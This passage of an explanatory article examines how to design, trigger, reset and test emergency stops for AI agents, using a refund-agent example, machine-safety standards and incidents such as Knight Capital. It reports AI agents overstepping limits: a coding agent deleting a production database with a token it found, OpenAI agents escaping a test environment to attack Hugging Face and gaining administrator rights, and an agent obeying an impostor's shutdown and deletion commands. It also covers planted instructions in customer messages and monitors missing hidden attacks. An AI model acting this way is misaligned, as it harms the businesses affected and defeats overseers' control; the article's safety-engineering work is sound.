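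After a stop, staff might return to a saved approval request and reject a refund that someone had approved earlier. The second result is that LangGraph ignored the new answer and applied the old one in all 80 runs with two Claude models. In a separate run, the tool then acted on the old decision a second time. Staff should therefore reject such a refund at the gate instead of relying on the checkpoint.

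Users have encountered these failures outside the tests. Six of the 13 public reports that Khan collected concern repeated work after a resumption, including one in which LangGraph's JavaScript version restarted from the beginning. Another, less direct report describes an approved call that ran twice. The reports don't show how often the problem occurs, and most come from LangGraph, which has the largest public issue tracker. Frameworks also change between versions, so a company should repeat the tests on the version it uses.

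### The inspection before a reset

ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, written for the IRC5 controller, requires someone to inspect the machine for the cause of the stop before releasing the button. Whoever inspects the refund agent has to answer four questions.

Before restarting the agent, staff should look for the cause of the stop. If the cause was a badly edited returns policy, they should correct it and then run the agent on that day's orders without credentials to see which refunds it would now issue. A false alarm also needs an explanation, such as a rise in returns after a holiday. If nobody can find a cause, the fault may still be there, and the retailer can keep the agent off or restart it with limits narrow enough that another failure would be tolerable.

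Staff should find out which of the payments with unknown outcomes went through before the agent restarts and adds new ones to the same records. If the bank can't answer until the morning, staff can block those 20 orders individually and release the rest.

**Does the agent's memory still contain the fault?** If an agent summarised the wrong policy in its notes as "customers may keep the goods", correcting the policy document would not change the note. Instructions that an attacker planted in a customer's message also remain in the saved conversation. Automatic checks can catch damaged data but not a false belief saved in the correct format, and frameworks don't always make these checks. Khan found that LangGraph saved data that broke the developer's format rules without warning, whereas AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, rejected saved state that someone had altered.

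The simplest remedy is to delete the agent's memory. A refund agent loses almost nothing this way, but if an agent has spent ten hours on a research task, staff might prefer to restore a checkpoint from before the fault. To do this, they need to know when the fault began, and they have to give the agent an up-to-date list of everything it has done since the checkpoint.

An agent should receive new credentials before it restarts. Reactivating the old ones would also reactivate every forgotten program that has a copy, so the reset itself would restart parts of the system. Staff should issue new credentials only to the parts they have inspected. These credentials should also carry fewer rights than before, for example permission to refund orders but not to issue vouchers, until the agent has worked correctly for a while.

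### Who may reset

Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, advice from a maker of safety equipment, explains that a person may reset a machine's emergency stop only at the device where somebody triggered it, not remotely from a control centre. Someone at the device is more likely to see whether a colleague is still in danger.

No particular screen gives a person such a view of an agent, so the inspection has to replace the location requirement. The reset function can require a named person to record the answers to the four questions before it releases the latch. As under the machine rule, if two people have pressed two buttons for different reasons, solving one problem must not release both stops, so the database should keep a separate entry for each press.

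ISO asks for an intentional human action to reset the stop, but the person who resets it need not be the one who pressed it. There is a good argument for choosing the person who pressed it, who knows what looked wrong and can tell whether the explanation accounts for it. A manager worried about delayed refunds might dismiss the concern too easily. But the person who pressed the stop may be a night-shift operator who can't read the agent's logs or who has gone home by the time the inspection is finished. Responsibility for the reset would also make pressing the stop more of a burden.

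It is reasonable to let anyone press the stop button but allow only a few trained people to reset it, after hearing from the person who pressed it. If the two disagree, the agent stays off until a third person decides. The agent must not be able to reset the stop, even indirectly. An agent that can operate a web browser, for example, could click the reset button on a dashboard. The reset should therefore require a login or a physical key that no program covered by the stop can access.

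### When a slow reset discourages pressing

A careful inspection prolongs the shutdown. If operators know that pressing the button will stop refunds for half a day, they will hesitate, and ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences will fail in practice.

The earlier threshold for pressing, *C* ÷ (*C* + 40,000), rises with *C*, the cost of a needless stop. Suppose the inspection takes four hours and each delayed refund costs the retailer 10 cents in complaints and staff time. At 200 refunds a minute, a needless stop then delays 48,000 refunds and costs 4,800 euros, so the operator should press only if the probability that the stop is needed exceeds about 11 percent.

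Skipping the inspection would solve this at the price of restarting a faulty agent. A better answer is to restore the service in stages. The fault in the example affects customers who have kept their goods. If the warehouse has scanned a returned parcel, the refund is almost certainly right, and the gate can check the scan without relying on the agent. Suppose such orders make up 80 percent of refunds, and staff can release them after half an hour. The number of delayed refunds falls to

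200 × 30 + 40 × 210 = 14,400,

which costs 1,440 euros and lowers the threshold to about 3.5 percent. If the staff are still uneasy, they can begin with a single worker, which limits the possible loss to 400 euros a minute instead of 8,000. Each stage needs its own deliberate release, and pressing the button again must stop everything.

The staged return of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models followed a similar pattern. According to Perez, the general release came only after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Perez notes that current legal provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of structured return.

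Restarting in stages works only if staff can identify a part of the agent's work that the fault doesn't affect. They usually can when the fault is a wrong policy. If somebody has broken into the harness, the warehouse scans may also be false, and the whole agent has to stay off until staff have ruled that out, however many customers are waiting.

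## Who or what triggers the stop, and how soon

Staff can take hours to inspect an agent once it is off, but the stop itself has to come quickly, because a faulty refund agent keeps paying customers until a person or an automatic trip triggers the stop. The retailer's gate lets only about 7 refunds through after the stop is triggered, but the delay before that can cost thousands.

### Noticing, deciding and pressing

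A person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the agent and then reach the button. Suppose an operator is watching the dashboard when the careless returns policy takes effect, and reacts quickly:

| Part of the delay | Time | Refunds issued meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 20 seconds | 67 |
| Deciding | 10 seconds | 33 |
| Pressing | 5 seconds | 17 |
| Total | 35 seconds | 117 |

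At 40 euros each, these refunds cost about 4,700 euros. A better button can shorten only the last 5 seconds.

Allowing 20 seconds for someone to notice is optimistic. A wrong refund looks like a correct one, and the total may stay at 200 a minute because the workers were already busy. At night there may be nobody at the dashboard. OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so noticing can take days.

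### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Deciding whether to stop a system can also account for most of the delay. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a fault in its automated trading system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the morning. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

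A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still contained an old function that no longer tracked how much of a customer's order it had filled, so it kept buying and selling. While processing 212 small customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. The loss averaged roughly 10 million dollars a minute.

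From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error, all before the market opened at 9:30. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large volume of positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

The technology team then looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

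An emergency stop is useful because operators can trigger it before they know what is wrong. If Knight's staff had disconnected the system before trying to fix it, their mistake with the seven servers would not have sent any orders.

A trip could have acted even sooner. The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight hadn't connected it to any control that blocked orders. Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on staff watching it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held about 6.65 billion dollars in unwanted positions. If these had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The account also held other kinds of positions, so a trip at 2 million dollars might have caused false alarms on ordinary days. At the same rate, a trip set a hundred times higher would still have stopped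 the trading in under a minute and a half.

One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when their losses exceeded a limit.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Some damage happens too fast for a person or most automatic trips to stop it. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

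The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* summarises the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, which the company hadn't realised allowed such deletions. The Verge advises some caution, since part of the explanation came from the chatbot itself, and adds that the company eventually got the data back.

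The operator with a 35-second delay would have been 26 seconds too late. An automatic stop triggered by the missing database would also have been too late, because a single request did all the damage. Only a safeguard that blocked the request before it ran could have prevented the damage, such as a gate that requires a person's approval to delete production data, or a token without permission to delete anything.

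Emergency stops work for harm that builds up in small amounts, such as wrong refunds and unwanted trades. If a single action can ruin a company, the action itself has to be limited.

### Why people do not press

People who notice a danger may still not press the stop button. In the escalator accident near Boston in February 2026, riders passed Steven McCluskey for more than twenty minutes while he was trapped, and none of them used the stop. Perez reports that two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, so some people were willing to help but didn't think of the button. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders that they can stop an escalator. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that reminders and practice help.

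When an aircraft comes in to land outside the limits for speed, height or position, the approach is unstable, and the crew must abandon the landing and "go around" for another attempt. Pilots have the training and authority to do this, but only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites.

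Most unstable approaches probably end in an ordinary landing, and each one makes the rule that pilots should abandon such approaches seem slightly overcautious. Similarly, an operator who has seen ten suspicious refund patterns turn out to be harmless starts to see stopping the agent as overcautious. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a system running. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown hurts a company's operations and competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argues in the same article that companies have to decide in advance how they will respond.

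The retailer can write down when an operator must press the stop button, for instance when three customers in a row have kept their goods, and promise that nobody will be punished for a false alarm. This makes pressing it less risky for the operator. Since having a rule didn't get most pilots to follow it, the retailer should also run drills and set up an automatic stop for the most serious conditions.

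#### How often somebody stops an AI system

Perez's survey of AI incidents gives a rough idea of how often available stops go unused. Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify each one separately under fixed rules. After excluding cases where AI was only incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 left.

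| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology or the legal authority was missing | 632 |

Only 32 of the 241 stops were technical cut-offs inside the AI system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers carried out the others.

The estimate that about 80 percent of cases had no stop is more reliable than the breakdown of those cases. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using a procedure fixed before it was applied to the full set of cases. Perez also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed 5, so the models can both be wrong even when they agree.

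The database also makes stops look rarer than they are. It collects things that went wrong, so an incident that somebody stopped before it caused any harm is less likely to appear. And under Perez's rules, withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop.

The survey contains little about agents like the retailer's. Only 120 of the incidents involved autonomous systems, and 81 of those involved physical harm. In 30 cases an autonomous system lacked the technology for a stop, but only 6 of these systems were software agents. Most of the rest were vehicles and robots. Autonomous systems were stopped in 32 percent of incidents and simple tools in 18 percent, though Perez considers the classification of autonomy less reliable than the other classifications.

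### What a trip should measure

An automatic stop should monitor a quantity that changes when something goes wrong. If an agent follows a careless returns policy, the number of refunds per minute may not change, so the share of refunds without a scanned parcel is a better measure. For example, 20 percent of refunds might normally have no scan, some because the goods never arrived, and the careless policy might raise that share to 60 percent.

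The agent takes 30 seconds to issue 100 refunds, and the retailer could count how many in each block of 100 lack a scan. An ordinary block has 20 on average, but sometimes more by chance. The table shows, for three trip settings, how often the trip would stop a healthy agent and how long it would take on average to catch a smaller fault that raises the share without a scan to only 30 percent.

| The trip stops the agent at | False alarms | Average time to catch the smaller fault |
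|---|---|---|
| 30 without a scan | About 32 a day | 1 minute |
| 35 without a scan | About one a day | 3 minutes |
| 40 without a scan | About one in three months | 24 minutes |

The large fault, at 60 percent, would almost certainly set off the trip in the first full block at all three settings, at most a minute, or 200 refunds, after the fault begins. With a limit of 40, the retailer would hardly notice the false alarms, but the smaller fault would last for about 4,800 refunds. A second trip that counts over ten minutes instead of 30 seconds could catch the smaller fault, since random variation matters less in a larger sample.

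These figures assume that refunds are independent of each other, which they aren't always. If the warehouse scanner breaks, every refund will lack a scan, and the trip will stop the agent even though it is working correctly. The retailer should try out its limits on several months of old records, including the weeks after Christmas.

A trip also misses any fault that doesn't change what it measures. If the agent began paying 400 euros instead of 40, the share without a scan would stay at 20 percent. The retailer can add a trip for the total amount, but it still needs the button for faults nobody foresaw.

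### How certain a trip has to be

The best setting depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The operator's earlier rule applies to a trip as well, with *H*, the harm that a stop would still avert, in place of the 40,000 euros. If *C* is again the cost of a needless stop and *p* the probability that the agent is doing harm, it is better to stop whenever

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*).

*H* includes only future harm. Once the agent at PocketOS had deleted the database, stopping it could no longer save the data, however certain everyone was that something had gone wrong.

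To use the rule, the retailer has to know *p* after an alarm, and this is often much lower than people expect. Suppose a monitor examines each batch of refunds that the agent runs. One batch in 10,000 is bad. The monitor detects 95 percent of the bad batches but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the good ones. In a million batches:

- 100 are bad, and the monitor raises an alarm on 95 of them.
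- 999,900 are good, and the monitor raises an alarm on 9,999 of them.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, so *p* after an alarm is 0.94 percent. Good batches are so common that even the monitor's small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

Stopping on every alarm is still worthwhile if *H* is more than about 105 times *C*. If a needless stop costs 400 euros (*C*) and letting a bad batch continue would cost another 40,000 (*H*), the threshold is 0.99 percent, and the trip should let the batch continue, though only by a narrow margin. If letting the batch continue could cost 4 million euros, the trip should clearly stop it.

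The retailer can also make the first response cheaper by having the bank hold the payments for just ten minutes while somebody looks at them. A false alarm might then cost 40 euros instead of 400. This lowers the threshold to 0.1 percent, and acting on every alarm is easily worthwhile.

Improving the detection rate hardly changes *p*. Even if the monitor caught every bad batch, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Reducing false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises *p* to about 9 percent. If false alarms stayed at 1 percent, adding a second monitor with the same error rates would raise *p* to 47 percent for batches that both flagged, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two language models that read the same log may well misjudge the same batches.

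A detection rate of 95 percent is also hard to reach when an agent is trying to avoid notice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 specially designed attacks, trying each one ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every try and caught only 8 on every try. The figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and real misbehaviour may be less carefully hidden. But a retailer worried about break-ins can't assume that nothing is wrong just because a monitor hasn't raised an alert.

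### Warnings before the harm

An emergency stop is most useful if it triggers before the harmful step. Agents often drift towards a violation through a series of steps that each look reasonable, so a monitor that judges every step separately would not flag a problem until the last one. Perez describes a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori, *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which a simple predictive monitor detected 94.7 percent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance.

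If each step takes 2 seconds, as in the refund example, the warning comes about 7 seconds before the violation. That is enough time for an automatic stop that closes the gate in 2 seconds, but not for an operator who needs 35 seconds. A research agent that spends several minutes on each step would give a person time to read the log. The share of harmless runs that set off the monitor matters at least as much as the 94.7 percent, because violations are rare in ordinary use.

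### Stopping unless a person objects

A company can combine the speed of an automatic stop with a person's judgment by having the agent stop after an alarm unless somebody confirms in time that the alarm is false. Normally, the agent keeps running after an alarm until somebody stops it, even if the person alerted is asleep or unsure.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for responding to alerts from an AI monitor, according to Axios. The monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it designed the monitor after learning what had happened, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new incident would be. The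 company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

The rule still depends on staff to carry out the pause. A timer outside the agent would be safer, because it would pause the agent even if nobody answered the alert. The right length of time depends on the agent. In 30 minutes the refund agent would issue 6,000 refunds worth 240,000 euros. If the bank held every payment for ten minutes, and the monitor noticed the fault within the first minute, staff could have eight minutes to investigate and still cancel all the wrong refunds.

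### False stop commands

An agent that stops too readily causes a different problem. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. According to Perez, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on his instructions. It had identified the owner mainly by the name and the tone of the messages.

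The shutdown alone would probably have been only a nuisance. The deletion and the transfer of rights did the lasting damage, and neither belongs in an emergency stop. If the stop function can only stop the agent, an impostor who triggers it gains very little. The command should also go directly to the gate instead of through the conversation, where the model has to infer who sent it.

Requiring a login before every stop is one remedy for false commands, but the person who sees the danger may not have an account. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat while only a child is at home. Anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and London's railway byelaws impose fines afterwards on people who stop one without an emergency.

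For the retailer, a 20-second login lets through 67 more refunds, worth about 2,700 euros. If a needless stop costs 400 euros, a button without a login is cheaper as long as there are fewer than seven false presses for each real emergency. A forgotten password would strengthen the case for omitting the login, since five minutes at the login screen would cost 40,000 euros.

This argument works for a few dozen employees but not for the public. If any customer could stop all refunds, a prankster or a competitor could do so every day. The retailer can put a physical button in the office, where only staff can reach it, and an on-screen button on a dashboard that operators keep open throughout their shift. The dashboard records who pressed the button without requiring any further input at that moment. Customers can have a "report a problem" button that alerts an operator, and several reports within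 a minute could trigger the stop.

A stop request to another company needs more proof of identity. If the retailer calls the bank's night desk to block all its payments, the bank can't tell whether the caller is an employee or a fraudster. The two companies should agree on a code in advance and store it where the agent can't read it.

### What the law treats as a reason to stop

In Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments, seven have binding stopping requirements, and their triggers differ. The EU's AI Act obliges a company that uses a high-risk system to suspend it when there is "reason to consider" that it presents a risk. In Korea, the head of a government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident, for instance by suspending the system. Perez finds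 that only these three laws are aimed at a system in operation. The other four, two from China, one from California and a second from Korea, mostly concern a service or its use.

The European wording comes closest to the rule *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*) because it allows a company to act on a suspicion. A company that waits for a serious incident acts only once *p* has reached 1, when some of the harm *H* has already occurred.

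#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A retailer that only rents a model would have no duties under the bill.

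The bill would also allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least 100 million dollars in damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

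The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force meanwhile. Disobeying it could cost up to 20 million dollars a day.

Some of these triggers don't require anyone to have been harmed, which is sensible, because an agent that hides from its monitor is already a warning sign. But the Secretary must consult two other officials and determine that an incident has already happened. This procedure could end an incident that lasts for days, like the one at Hugging Face. It would have been too slow to help PocketOS or even Knight Capital, so companies would still need their own stop buttons and automatic trips.

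The definition also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, but they had left the environment meant to contain them. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the bill would have covered the attack, and Congress should clarify this.

Hall reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described the kill-switch measures, including another bill in the Senate, as proposals.

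#### California's executive order

California has considered the question twice. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to perform a "full shutdown" of their most powerful models and to state in advance when they would do so. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is part of *C* in the rule above.

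On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order that revives parts of the bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). MyNewsLA reports in *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) that the order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to implement recent AI oversight laws faster. Companies could eventually face independent safety checks and be required to have an emergency kill switch.

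*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November Newsom presented an expert panel's recommendations for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The order instructs state agencies, so any requirement that companies build a kill switch would have to come from later rules or a new law.

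## How reliable the stop itself must be

Even with a good trip and a quick operator, the retailer can fail to stop the agent because the stop itself is broken. Such a fault usually gives no warning. If somebody moves the gate to a new server but the stop function keeps the old address, refunds continue as normal and the dashboard still shows a red button. Unless someone tests the stop, nobody notices the fault until an emergency.

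### How machine builders grade a stop

On a machine, the input of the stop equipment is the button, the logic is a relay or safety controller, and the output is the switches that cut power to the drives. If any of these fails, the stop fails. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, describe a large machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. They calculate the stop's reliability for the worst place, which in their example involves one button, the logic and three drives. They leave out the other devices because a person presses only one button and only some drives can injure someone at any one place.

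For the refund agent, the input is the dashboard button, the logic is the service that records the stop, and the output is the gate that blocks payments.

The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these chains into five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not act when needed. The last column converts the failure rates into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to a dangerous failure |
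|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to reach at least performance level c, according to *Not-Halt- und Not-Aus-Einrichtungen* (2024), advice from the German accident insurer BG RCI. A single chain of simple, well-tried parts can reach that level. The retailer could hardly use such a chain, because a server running a gate is a complex component, and DGUV's *Vierte Ausgabe der DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that complex components don't count as well-tried.

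Hauke and colleagues write that emergency stops, as complementary measures, by definition need no particular performance level. They still apply the requirements of ISO 13849-1 to an emergency stop, because people rely on it when the guards have failed. In their example of a paper-cutting guillotine, the emergency stop reaches performance level e because it uses safety functions that the machine already has at that level. The retailer can similarly connect the stop button to the gate it already relies on for approvals, instead of building a separate mechanism that would go unused for long periods.

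### The chance that the stop fails when needed

A failure rate per hour suits a safety function that acts often. The current edition of the standard, ISO (2023), excludes low-demand functions, which DGUV explains as those needed less than once a year, and refers to IEC 61508 for them. The retailer might need its emergency stop once in several years, so the useful figure is the probability that the stop fails when it is needed.

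Suppose silent faults appear at an average rate of *λ* a year. The retailer tests the stop every *T* years and immediately repairs any fault it finds. A fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or *T* ÷ 2. The stop is therefore out of order for a fraction of the time equal to about

*λ* × *T* ÷ 2,

as long as *λ* × *T* is small. An emergency at a random moment has the same probability of finding the stop broken.

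If the stop develops one silent fault every two years, *λ* is 0.5. With monthly tests, the stop would fail in 0.5 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2, or about 2 percent, of emergencies. Weekly tests would reduce that to about 0.5 percent. This fault rate is about 57 per million hours, which would put the stop in level a. A stop at the weaker end of level c would fail in 1.3 percent of emergencies even if the retailer tested it once a year.

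The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the weekly test checks only that the gate closes, and a fifth of all faults lie elsewhere, for instance in the revocation of the bank key. If the retailer checks the whole chain only once a year, the probability of failure becomes

0.5 × (0.8 × (1 ÷ 52) ÷ 2 + 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.4 percent,

more than ten times the figure for complete weekly tests. A complete test every month would reduce it to 0.8 percent, so the retailer gains more from testing the neglected parts than from testing the gate every day.

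### Why the formula fits software poorly

Programs don't wear out the way relays can. Hauke and colleagues distinguish random component failures from systematic failures, which come from errors in the specification or design, or from later modifications. Removing a systematic failure requires changing the design or the way people use the system, not just repairing a part. They warn that good failure rates don't help if the designer has overlooked something fundamental. For example, a gate that never crashes still can't stop a sub-agent that nobody connected to it.

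Software faults also tend to appear when something changes instead of at a steady rate. If the retailer makes ten changes a week and each has a one in a thousand chance of silently breaking the stop, that also comes to about one fault every two years. Because the retailer knows when it makes these changes, it can run an automatic test after each one, which would find most of the faults within minutes. A weekly test would leave them undetected for three or four days on average, but it is still necessary because the bank and the cloud company make changes without telling the retailer.

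#### Two copies of the same mistake

Machine builders often install two channels so that the stop works even if one fails. If each channel fails in 2 percent of emergencies, and the failures are independent, both fail together in only

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 percent.

If a tenth of the failures affect both channels, for example because they share a power supply, the figure rises to about 0.2 percent. If both channels run the same program and the fault is in that program, the figure is 2 percent again and the second channel adds no protection. Two different methods, such as a gate at the retailer and a key that the bank can block, are much less likely to have the same fault.

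The emergency itself can also break the stop. A single bad update can both make the agent issue wrong refunds and disconnect it from the stop function. An intruder who takes over the agent will probably look for the stop function in order to disable it. The formula doesn't cover these cases, because it holds only when the emergency and the stop's failure are unrelated. The probability of failure is then far above 2 percent, however often the retailer tests.

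### What the proofs about SoundGate cover

Tests can miss design errors, so Khan used a mathematical proof to check SoundGate, the gate that every side effect has to pass. The proof shows that a simplified model of the gate's decision rules has the gate's four properties, which cover approvals, rejections, repeated actions and cancelled runs.

One program proved these properties for requests that arrive one after another. A second checked every possible order of simultaneous requests in small cases, the largest with about 75 million distinct states, and found no violation. A third extended the proof to any number of runs and actions.

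The proofs apply to the model, not to the program that runs. To connect the two, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations, and their results matched every time. By the statistical rule of three, *n* tests without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Here that means less than one difference in 4 million operations, but only for operations like those in the test. Khan also checked the running code for errors that occur when two threads use it at once, and sent it 180,000 malformed messages, none of which made it release an action.

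The work exposed defects that earlier tests had missed. One allowed an action waiting for approval to be released twice if the agent resubmitted it in a certain way. Another left the gate with contradictory records after a late rejection. Khan names a different pair of defects elsewhere in the study, so the exact number is unclear.

The important property of an emergency stop is that nothing from a cancelled run gets through. Khan's evidence for this property is strong, but it covers only the logic in the middle of the chain, not the button, the operating system, the disk or the tools that are supposed to request permission from the gate. Khan lists most of these as things a user still has to trust. The retailer can't learn from any proof whether its stop command also cancels the nightly job's runs.

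### Keeping the stop independent of the agent

The stop should share as little as possible with the agent. Companies often put the stop button on the same dashboard as everything else, which makes the stop depend on three things that can fail in an emergency:

- The agent's host. If the stop function runs on the workers' server and a runaway worker uses up the memory, the stop function may not respond.
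- The network. If the agent floods the company's network with requests, the stop command may be delayed or lost.
- The login system. If staff need the company-wide login to open the dashboard, a failure there locks them out. An agent that has gained administrator rights, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might also lock them out deliberately.

The retailer can run the stop function on a small separate server with its own network connection and accounts. It should use a different cloud company from the agent's, since two servers in one data centre can lose power together. The stop cannot be completely independent, because it still has to reach the gate and the bank. A telephone call to the bank's night desk is slow, but it is a good last resort because it uses almost none of the same equipment.

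Machines with wireless controls have a similar problem, because a person may press a button that has lost its connection. BG RCI explains that such a machine also needs at least one emergency stop mounted on it, and that people must be able to see whether the wireless one is working, for instance from a light or a change of colour. A stop button on a dashboard should likewise turn grey as soon as it loses contact with the gate, and show where the nearest other button is.

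### Authority that lapses

Even an independent stop command can get lost. The retailer can guard against this by making the gate work like the short-lived tokens, so that all of the agent's authority expires unless a separate service keeps renewing it. Pressing the button stops the renewals, and so does any failure that cuts the connection.

Railways have long used this principle in the automatic air brake. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if the train breaks apart, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. Perez notes that Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes in 1893.

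Suppose the gate requests a new permission from the renewal service every second, and each permission lasts one minute. An operator presses the button, but a network fault prevents the command from reaching the gate. The renewal service issues no further permissions, or can't deliver them, so the gate closes after at most a minute. Until then the agent can issue 200 refunds, worth 8,000 euros. Without the expiry, the agent would continue until somebody repaired the network.

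The disadvantage is that ordinary network faults now also stop the agent. Suppose the connection fails 100 times a year. Of these failures, 80 last less than 10 seconds, 15 last between 10 seconds and a minute, 4 last between one and ten minutes, and one lasts longer. Suppose also that a needless stop costs 400 euros, that the retailer has a real emergency every two years, and that the stop command gets lost in one emergency out of ten. The table compares three renewal periods under these assumptions.

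| Permission lasts | Most refunds after a lost command | Needless stops a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 | 20 | About 8,100 euros |
| 1 minute | 200 | 5 | 2,400 euros |
| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 1 | 4,400 euros |

A one-minute permission costs the least of the three. With 10 seconds, nearly all the cost comes from needless stops, and with 10 minutes, most of it comes from wrong refunds. Longer permissions would make more sense if the connection were more reliable. Shorter ones would make more sense if an intruder could cut the connection on purpose, because the stop command would then get lost in most emergencies instead of one in ten.

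The retailer can make needless stops less disruptive by letting the agent resume automatically after a brief loss of connection, if the stop database shows that nobody pressed the button during the lapse. If someone did press it, the agent must stay stopped when the connection returns. BG RCI gives the same rule for wireless controls, where neither a lost connection nor a restart of the control may reset an emergency stop.

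The renewal service can fail dangerously too. If a programming error makes it renew permissions without checking the stop database, the agent keeps its authority after someone presses stop. The gate also needs a reliable way to measure time, such as a counter of elapsed seconds, because setting a clock back by an hour would extend a one-minute permission by an hour.

### Drills on the live system

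The retailer has to test the stop function by pressing the real button while the real agent is running. A test environment usually has its own credentials, its own gate and very little traffic, so a drill there can't show that the stop function has the right key for the real bank. Summer Yue's instruction to the email agent also worked on a small test inbox before it failed on the real one.

A drill for the refund agent could go as follows.

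1. An operator who doesn't normally handle emergencies presses the button, without help.
2. The harness submits a refund of one cent to an account that the retailer owns. The gate should refuse it.
3. An engineer tries the same payment with the agent's key but without going through the gate. The bank should refuse it.
4. The engineer finds the last payment in the bank's records and calculates the stop latency from it. The dashboard's own report doesn't count.
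5. Staff reset the stop and check that nothing started before they gave the command.

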